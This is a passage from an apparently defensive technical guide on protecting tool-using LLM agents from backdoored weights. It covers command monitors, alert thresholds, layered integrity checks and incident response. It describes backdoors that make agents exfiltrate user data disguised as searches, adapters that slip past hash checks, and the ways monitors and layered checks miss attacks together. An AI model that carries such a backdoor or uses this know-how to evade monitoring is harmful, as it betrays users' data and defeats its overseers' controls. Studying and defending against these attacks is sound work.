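Other evidence from 2026 suggests that existing guardrails are a weak defence against this kind of backdoor. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) trained agents to retrieve a user's stored details and send them out disguised as an ordinary search. The triggers were combinations of everyday words from a particular field. They tested the attack against systems that rank retrieved documents and against two guardrail products, and Pallakonda and colleagues report that none stopped it. Those defences screened the text that came back to the agent,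 so the result does not show how well a monitor of outgoing commands would work.

### Checking tool calls against the user's request

Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that examines each command before the harness runs it:

1. A small classifier with 66 million parameters reads the command on its own and rates it as safe, warning or critical. This takes about 4 milliseconds.
2. If the rating is safe or warning, the command runs.
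3. If the rating is critical, a larger language model, called the judge, reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies the command.
4. If the judge rejects the command or gives an unreadable verdict, the monitor blocks it.

They tested several versions on 10,007 terminal commands:

| Version | Malicious commands flagged | Legitimate commands flagged | Commands sent to the judge | Average delay |
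|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | None | 4 ms |
| Qwen3.5-2B judges critical commands | 100% | 1.73% | 42.9% | 520 ms |
| Qwen3.5-2B also judges warnings | 100% | 4.45% | 63.2% | 764 ms |
| gpt-5-nano judges critical commands | 100% | 0.67% | 42.9% | 1,990 ms |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B judges critical commands | 99.94% | 0.73% | 42.9% | 658 ms |

The classifier alone would have blocked about one legitimate command in six. The researchers recommend adding Qwen3.5-2B as the judge for critical commands, which reduced the false positive rate to 1.73% without sending users' conversations to an outside company. Sending the judge the warnings as well increased false positives without detecting any more attacks. The smallest judge approved two malicious commands that the classifier alone would have blocked.

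The average delay would probably be shorter in real use. The published rates imply that about a third of the test commands were malicious, and the classifier sent all of those to the judge. If almost every command were legitimate, the judge would receive about 16% of them, and the average delay would fall to roughly 0.2 seconds.

The monitor detected 100% of the malicious commands, but every command was the same upload placed in a different conversation, so the experiment did not test whether the monitor would detect other attacks. The researchers had also used those conversations to train the poisoned models. It is encouraging that the classifier's own training data did not include the upload.

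A judge could also approve a command that suits the request but has one wrong detail. If a user asks the agent to back up a folder to cloud storage, an upload is reasonable, and only the destination reveals the attack. A list of approved network addresses, enforced outside the model, would block an upload to any other address even if the judge approved the command. Matsuoka counts this kind of independent control over an agent's actions among the most reliable defences, because the damage depends on what the harness allows the model to do. For example, a malicious model cannot send data out if it has no network access.

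Monitoring commands can also help before release. Pallakonda and colleagues gave their models ordinary requests without the trigger, but raised the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. At a temperature of 2.0, the poisoned models issued the malicious command on about 2% to 4% of requests, while the clean models never did. The researchers already knew which command to look for, and they have not tested whether the classifier could recognise an unknown one this way.

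### How many alerts to expect

If a monitor checks one million legitimate requests a day with a false positive rate of 0.1%, it produces 1,000 false alerts. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 83 hours, more than ten people could do in an eight-hour day. The table assumes one command per request, so an agent that issues five commands per request could produce up to five times as many alerts.

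| False positive rate | False alerts per day | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 8 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 83 |
| 0.67%, as with the gpt-5-nano judge | 6,700 | 558 |
| 1.73%, as with the Qwen3.5-2B judge | 17,300 | 1,442 |

Real attacks would be hard to find in such a queue. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, if ten requests a day activated a backdoor and the monitor flagged all of them, they would make up about 1% of the alerts.

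#### Setting thresholds

The organisation can set a target false positive rate based on the number of alerts its staff can review. If they can review 100 a day, the target is about 0.01%. The organisation can then look for a threshold that meets this target by running the monitor on past requests it believes are clean. If around 30,000 requests produce no alerts, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%. The agent in this example receives that many requests in under an hour, though a longer period would give a better mix of tasks.

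The organisation then has to run its backdoored controls at the same threshold, because a threshold high enough to keep the review queue short may also miss most attacks. It can use a lower threshold for blocking a command automatically than for alerting a person, because an agent can often finish the task another way after a mistaken block, whereas every alert takes up a reviewer's time.

#### Sampling

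Checking a random sample of requests takes less work than checking them all, but it is a poor way to find rare events. Suppose the organisation examines 1% of requests in detail. If a backdoor activates ten times, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. The chance reaches 95% after roughly 300 activations. An attacker who needs only one successful upload would probably escape notice.

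Sampling is more useful for measuring how well the monitor works. Reviewers can examine a sample of the commands the monitor approved and estimate how often it misses ordinary problems. Every command that could do serious harm needs a check.

#### Which actions should wait

How long an action should wait depends on whether anyone can undo it and whether it sends anything outside the organisation. For the agent in the running case, reasonable rules would be:

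| Action | Check |
|---|---|
| Reading project files or running tests on an isolated copy | Record the action and let it run |
| Editing files that have a saved history | Let it run and check it soon afterwards |
| Sending data to an approved address | Wait for the classifier, and for the judge if the rating is critical |
| Reading credentials, contacting a new address or running a downloaded script | Block by default, and wait for the judge if the task needs an exception |
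| Deleting backups, changing permissions or making payments | Wait for a person's approval |

The last group has to stay small. Pallakonda and colleagues describe how users who review every command at first tend to switch to automatic approval after the agent has worked well for a while. Someone who approves hundreds of harmless commands a day is also likely to miss a malicious one. The approval screen should display the exact command, because the agent's description may leave out the harmful part.

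The monitor should also check commands in sequence. In the attack by Zhang and Pei, the agent first looked up stored information about the user and then made a search that looked normal. Either step could pass a check on its own. A rule that holds outgoing requests for a closer check once the agent has read personal data or credentials would cover this case, even if the monitor didn't detect the trigger or the disguised search.

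## Combining the layers and responding to an alarm

The organisation in the running case now has a check for every stage from download to daily use. To combine them, it needs to know which kinds of tampering each one detects. In the table below, "catches" means a layer detects nearly every case, provided the organisation has what the layer needs, such as a trusted original. "Partly" means it detects some cases, and "misses" means it detects none except by luck.

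| Where the tampering happens | Signature and file hashes | Package inspection | Tensor hashes | Repeated conversion | Backdoor tests | Weight rechecks in memory | Behaviour monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Partly | Misses | Partly |
| Publisher's own training | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Partly | Misses | Partly |
| Storage or download: weights | Catches | Misses | Catches | Misses | Partly | Partly | Partly |
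| Storage or download: other files | Catches | Catches | Misses | Misses | Partly | Misses | Partly |
| Quantisation by a third party | Misses | Misses | Misses | Catches | Partly | Misses | Partly |
| Fine-tuning by a third party | Misses | Misses | Partly | Misses | Partly | Misses | Partly |
| Loading: a poisoned library | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Memory while the model runs | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Catches | Partly |

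The organisation needs both identity checks and behavioural checks. As the first two rows show, identity checks cannot detect a model that was already harmful when its publisher signed it. Behavioural checks cover a finite number of inputs, and many different sets of weights would give the same answers to all of them, so passing these checks does not prove that the weights are unchanged.

Repeating a conversion doesn't detect an edit to the original weights, because the repeat converts the edit too. Rechecks in memory detect a change to the organisation's stored copy only if the change was made after the organisation created its reference list. No layer fully covers a poisoned library, which can steal credentials without involving the model. Defending against that takes ordinary software security, such as pinning library versions and restricting the machine's network access.

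Whether a hash check catches a change also depends on what the reference covers. *BadEngram* (2026) describes backdoors in the memory components that some language models have beside their usual layers. A check against a publisher-signed manifest accepted the clean model and rejected the altered one, but it would have missed the change if the manifest had left those components out. A check also has to reject additions. Das (2026) inserted a 136-kilobyte backdoored adapter between two layers of a Cisco security model and reports that the modified model passes a byte-for-byte hash comparison. A program that compares only the tensors it expects won't detect extra ones, so the organisation's check should fail on any tensor or file that isn't on its list.

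### How much two layers miss together

Suppose that a scan misses 12.2% of backdoors and a monitor misses 10%. The first figure is the rate at which the scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues missed fixed-reply backdoors, and the second is an assumption. The share that gets past both is:

P(both miss) = P(scan misses) × P(monitor misses, given that the scan missed)

If the scan and the monitor fail independently, both miss 0.122 × 0.10, or 1.2%, of backdoors. But if every backdoor that defeats the monitor also defeats the scan, both miss 10%, and the scan adds nothing to the monitor's protection.

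The truth is probably in between, because some backdoors are harder for every method. Take 1,000 backdoors, of which 900 have a fixed text trigger and 100 respond to something else, such as a topic. The numbers below are invented to match the two overall rates:

| Trigger | Backdoors | Scan misses | Monitor misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | 900 | 42 | 40 | 2 |
| Anything else | 100 | 80 | 60 | 48 |
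| Total | 1,000 | 122 | 100 | 50 |

The failures within each row are independent, but 5% of all the backdoors get past both layers, four times as many as the simple multiplication predicts. Nearly all of these are the type that both methods handle badly.

Dung and Mai (2025) make the same point about AI safety methods in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures were perfectly correlated. They conclude that a less reliable safeguard can be worth more than a more reliable one if it fails in different circumstances from the others. In the example above, a monitor that missed 20% of each type of backdoor would let 2.4% past both layers, about half as many as the monitor that missed 10%.

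Layers can fail together because they share an assumption. MetaBackdoor, whose trigger is the length of the input, could defeat an input filter, a scanner that looks for recurring strings, and a red team that only inserts suspicious phrases, because all three assume that the trigger is a piece of text. If the organisation uses the publisher's base model both as the reference for its hashes and as the "clean" model in an activation comparison, a backdoor in that model defeats both checks. And if one administrator's account can change the stored model, the hash list and the monitor's logs, an intruder who takes over that account can defeat three layers.

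The organisation could measure the overlap by running both layers on its backdoored controls and counting those that both miss. However, it would need about 250 varied controls with no joint misses to show, with 95% confidence, that the joint miss rate was below 1.2%. Without such a test, it should assume that the joint miss rate is closer to the better layer's miss rate than to the product of the two layers' miss rates.

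Adding layers also adds false alarms. If seven independent checks each wrongly flag 5% of clean models, about 30% of clean models will fail at least one. Requiring two checks to agree before raising an alarm reduces false alarms, but in the first example it would raise the share of missed backdoors to about 21%, even if the checks fail independently.

Pooling the scores before deciding can work better. Zeng and colleagues built a detector for their own neuron edits that doesn't need the original model for comparison. Three measurements based on how the attack works detected 80% of edited models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones. Two others, suggested by AI agents that had inspected the weights, detected 91.4% but wrongly flagged 32.3%. A classifier using all five measurements detected 91.4% and wrongly flagged 9.7%. The test set had only 35 edited and 31 clean models, and every edit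 came from the same family of attacks, so the detector might do much worse on other attacks.

### The order of the gates

Each check can serve as a gate that the model has to pass before it goes further. Cheap gates should come first, because there is no reason to spend a day scanning a model whose file contains a trojan. Some gates also depend on others:

| Gate | Why it comes at this point | Main cost for the 8-billion-parameter model |
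|---|---|---|
| 1. Signature and file hashes | Later results are useless if they describe the wrong files | Seconds of computing, and time to confirm the expected signer |
| 2. Package inspection | It must finish before any software loads the model | Staff time to read unfamiliar code or templates |
| 3. Tensor hashes | They fix the original that the conversion starts from | Seconds to minutes |
| 4. Conversion, adapter and hashes of the result | Tests apply only to the version tested | Two matching conversions |
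| 5. Scan and comparison with a trusted model | They need the final weights, and can suggest triggers to the red team | GPU time, in some cases more than a day |
| 6. Red-teaming in the real harness with imitation tools | It needs the complete package and the scan's suspected triggers | Thousands of runs, and staff time |
| 7. Limited release with monitoring | The monitor's thresholds come from the controls used in testing | Continuous computing and review |

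In the running case, the organisation has a 4-bit model, an adapter and a signed list of their hashes after the first four gates. It runs gates 5 and 6 on exactly that combination, then restricts the agent's tools and gives it to a few users before a wider release. If the organisation later changes the adapter, it can keep the base model's results from the first three gates, but it has to put the new combination through the remaining gates.

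The organisation should set the agent's permissions and network rules at the start, even though they take effect last, because they require little effort and do not depend on any test result.

#### What a small organisation should do first

A small organisation can get much of the benefit without a scanner. It should:

1. download an official release in safetensors or GGUF format and keep custom code turned off;
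2. record the exact version and its hashes, and compare the chat template with the publisher's;
3. do its own quantisation instead of downloading someone else's;
4. give the agent only the files, credentials and network addresses it needs;
5. log every command, and require approval for the few that could do serious harm;
6. keep the previous verified version ready to run.

These steps first deal with malicious code and templates, then limit the damage from an undetected backdoor. They are consistent with Zeng and colleagues' advice that users should prefer traceable releases and treat an audit as evidence, not a guarantee.

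#### What a high-stakes deployment adds

An organisation whose agent could move money or control equipment has reason to use every layer of defence. It should also assign the model store, the hash list and the monitor to different people, and recheck the weights on protected hardware. Zeng and colleagues recommend testing the agent's platform with a model with a known backdoor, as well as with prompt injections. Doing this with a harmless payload and without warning staff tests both the monitor and the people who answer the alarm.

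AI agents could also audit the weights. Zeng and colleagues gave two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, up to two hours with each of 114 edited and 103 clean checkpoints, without an original for comparison. Astra flagged 72.8% of the edited checkpoints but reached no verdict on 99% of the clean ones. Opus flagged 56.1% of the edited checkpoints and wrongly cleared 41.2%. Astra's audits can therefore raise an alarm but almost never clear a model, and a clean verdict from Opus is weak evidence that a model is unedited. Using both would leave about 12% of the edited checkpoints unflagged if their misses were independent, but up to 27% if they tended to miss the same ones.

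### Published layered designs

Microsoft describes defence in depth as a secure build and deployment pipeline, evaluation and red-teaming, monitoring in production, and governance that allows quick repairs. It presents its scanner as one component of this defence, not a "silver bullet". In more specific guidance from November 2026, which Pogorelec summarises, Microsoft advises organisations to compare every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. It also advises them to run agent-written code in a sandbox (an isolated environment), restrict outgoing traffic and require a person's approval for high-impact tool calls. The last three measures are not in the coverage table because they detect nothing, but they limit what a backdoored agent can do wherever its backdoor came from.

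The "OWASP 2026 reference architecture" is Das's proposal from a conference talk in November 2026. It is not a standard from OWASP, the non-profit security organisation that held the conference. It has four steps:

1. When a model arrives, create a bill of materials that includes a hash of the model's structure and contents.
2. Bind this to an OMS signature, so that nobody can separate the two records.
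3. Scan the weights automatically before release.
4. Check the model whenever it loads, and send any difference from the approved version to the staff on call.

The fourth step usefully adds to Microsoft's outline by making a named team responsible for the alarm. Das reports that the scanner always located the inserted layer in tests against the Cisco adapter, but these tests give no detection rate for other attacks. The design also leaves out behaviour monitoring, which Das advises using alongside it.

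Government advice is broader but less detailed. The US National Security Agency and its partners published guidance on AI supply chains in March 2026. It covers data, models, software, hardware and outside services, according to NCSC New Zealand's *Joint Guidance* (2026) page. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports that the guidance recommends safe file formats, repeated performance tests and a registry of verified model versions. The registry is most useful after an alarm, when staff need to know which version they can go back to.

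RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* includes a table similar to the one above, but it lists the phases of an AI system's life in which each control applies. Incident response applies in all four phases and runtime monitoring in the last two. An organisation could use the table to plan work, but would still need to know what each control can detect.

### The risk of false confidence

Critics of layered defence can argue that passed checks make a model look safer than it is. A manager who sees that a model passed four identity checks may not realise that these checks provide no evidence of safety if the model was poisoned before publication.

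Users may also rely on an integrity check that their software never performs. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw called Plugin4Shell in four major coding agents. The agents were supposed to lock each plugin to a reviewed version by its hash, but they never verified that the code they received matched the hash.

Weak layers can also wear out the people who operate them. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) tested a scanner on 22 models. It labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious". Staff who had to investigate every "suspicious" label would soon stop taking it seriously, and if they ignored it, they would miss the fifth backdoor.

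Defenders of layering reply that no single check covers every row of the table, so removing the weak checks would leave some rows unprotected. This is convincing for layers that detect different things, but not for a second scanner with the same blind spots as the first. According to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the 2026 International AI Safety Report favours layered safeguards but finds limited evidence that current measures work in real conditions.

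To reduce the risk of false confidence, the organisation should use its release record to list each row of the coverage table, the layers that apply to it, and the date each layer last detected a deliberate test case, rather than adding up passes. If a row has only "partly" entries, the record should also state what limits the damage when those layers fail.

### Responding to an alarm

The right response depends on which layer raised the alarm:

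| Alarm | First action | What to find out next |
|---|---|---|
| Hash mismatch before loading | Keep the file, but do not load it | Does a fresh copy from the publisher match? |
| Hash mismatch in memory | Cut the agent's access to tools and networks, and copy the weights before restarting | Which tensors changed, and did the hardware report errors? |
| Failed signature | Do not load the model | Is the signature missing, invalid or from an unexpected signer? |
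| Positive scan | Stop the release, or suspend the agent if it is already in use | Does the suspected trigger cause a harmful action in a sandbox? |
| Runtime alert | Block the command, pause the agent and replace any credentials it could read | Did the same command or address appear earlier in the logs? |

A signature check may fail for an innocent reason, such as the publisher moving to a new signing account. The organisation should confirm this through a contact it already had, since an attacker who controls the hub page could post an explanation there. A valid signature can also become suspect later. If publishing credentials are stolen, as in the case NSFOCUS describes, the organisation should stop trusting anything signed while the thief had access.

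#### Isolation and evidence

Staff should first isolate an agent already in use by disconnecting its tools and network, but leave the machine running if they can. Restarting reloads the weights from disk, which may undo a change in memory and destroy the only evidence of it.

*The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a proposal posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts preserving evidence ahead of settling on an explanation. For the running case, the evidence includes:

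- the weights in memory, the files on disk and the hashes of both;
- the complete text the model received, including its standing instructions and tool results;
- the commands it issued, with the times and results;
- the sampling settings, software versions and type of processor.

This list is close to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Defending AI Systems*, which recommends recording prompts, model activity, tool use and changes to an agent's stored memory. OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* adds that each alert should have its own identifier, a severity rating and a description of the behaviour. The organisation has to start these logs before an incident. Microsoft warns that the same prompt may give a different result the next day, so staff may be unable to reproduce an event they did not record.

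#### Finding the cause

After a hash mismatch, staff can use the tensor list to narrow the search. If no tensor differs, the change is in the metadata, the template or some added data. If nearly all of them differ, the most likely cause is the wrong version or precision. If only a few differ, staff should fetch the originals and subtract them from the suspect tensors. A large change to a few neurons suggests a deliberate edit, while a single flipped bit may be a memory fault or a Rowhammer attack.

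After a positive scan, staff can test the base model at 16 bits, then the 4-bit version, then the 4-bit version with the adapter. The first version that reacts to the suspected trigger shows which step introduced or activated the behaviour. If no version does anything harmful, the positive result may still be correct, so staff should choose another model for a high-stakes deployment.

A runtime alert is the hardest to explain because a prompt injection can lead to the same command as a backdoor. Staff can run the recorded input in a sandbox on three models: the weights saved from memory, a verified copy of the same model, and an unrelated model. If only the saved weights produce the command, something probably changed them. If the saved weights and the verified copy both produce it but the unrelated model does not, a backdoor is more likely. If all three produce it, the cause is probably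 an instruction in the input. These results are only clues, since the unrelated model may be better at resisting injections.

#### Returning to a verified version

The organisation can usually restore service with the last version in its registry, after verifying the hashes again. It has to restore the template, adapter and libraries as well as the weights. It should also check the agent's stored notes, because an attacker's instructions there would survive a change of model. The Coalition for Secure AI's guidance raises the question of whether to clear such memory or rebuild the database behind it.

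Reverting to an earlier version does not help if the backdoor came from the publisher's training, because earlier versions built on the same base model probably contain it too. The organisation then has to switch to another publisher's model or run the agent without its tools. Dung and Mai recommend keeping alternative safety methods in reserve for when conditions change, and a tested second model would serve the same purpose.

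#### Informing the publisher

The organisation should send the publisher the exact version, its hashes, the source and time of the download, the list of changed tensors and the steps that reproduce the behaviour. If an intruder may control the publisher's hub account, the organisation must send the report through another channel. It should also notify the hub's operators, so that they can withdraw the files, and anyone who received a copy from the organisation.

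The trigger should stay private at first. Anyone who learns it could activate the backdoor in every other agent that runs the same model, so the publisher and the hub need time to warn users. Zeng and colleagues told security teams at Microsoft and elsewhere about their attack months before publishing it.
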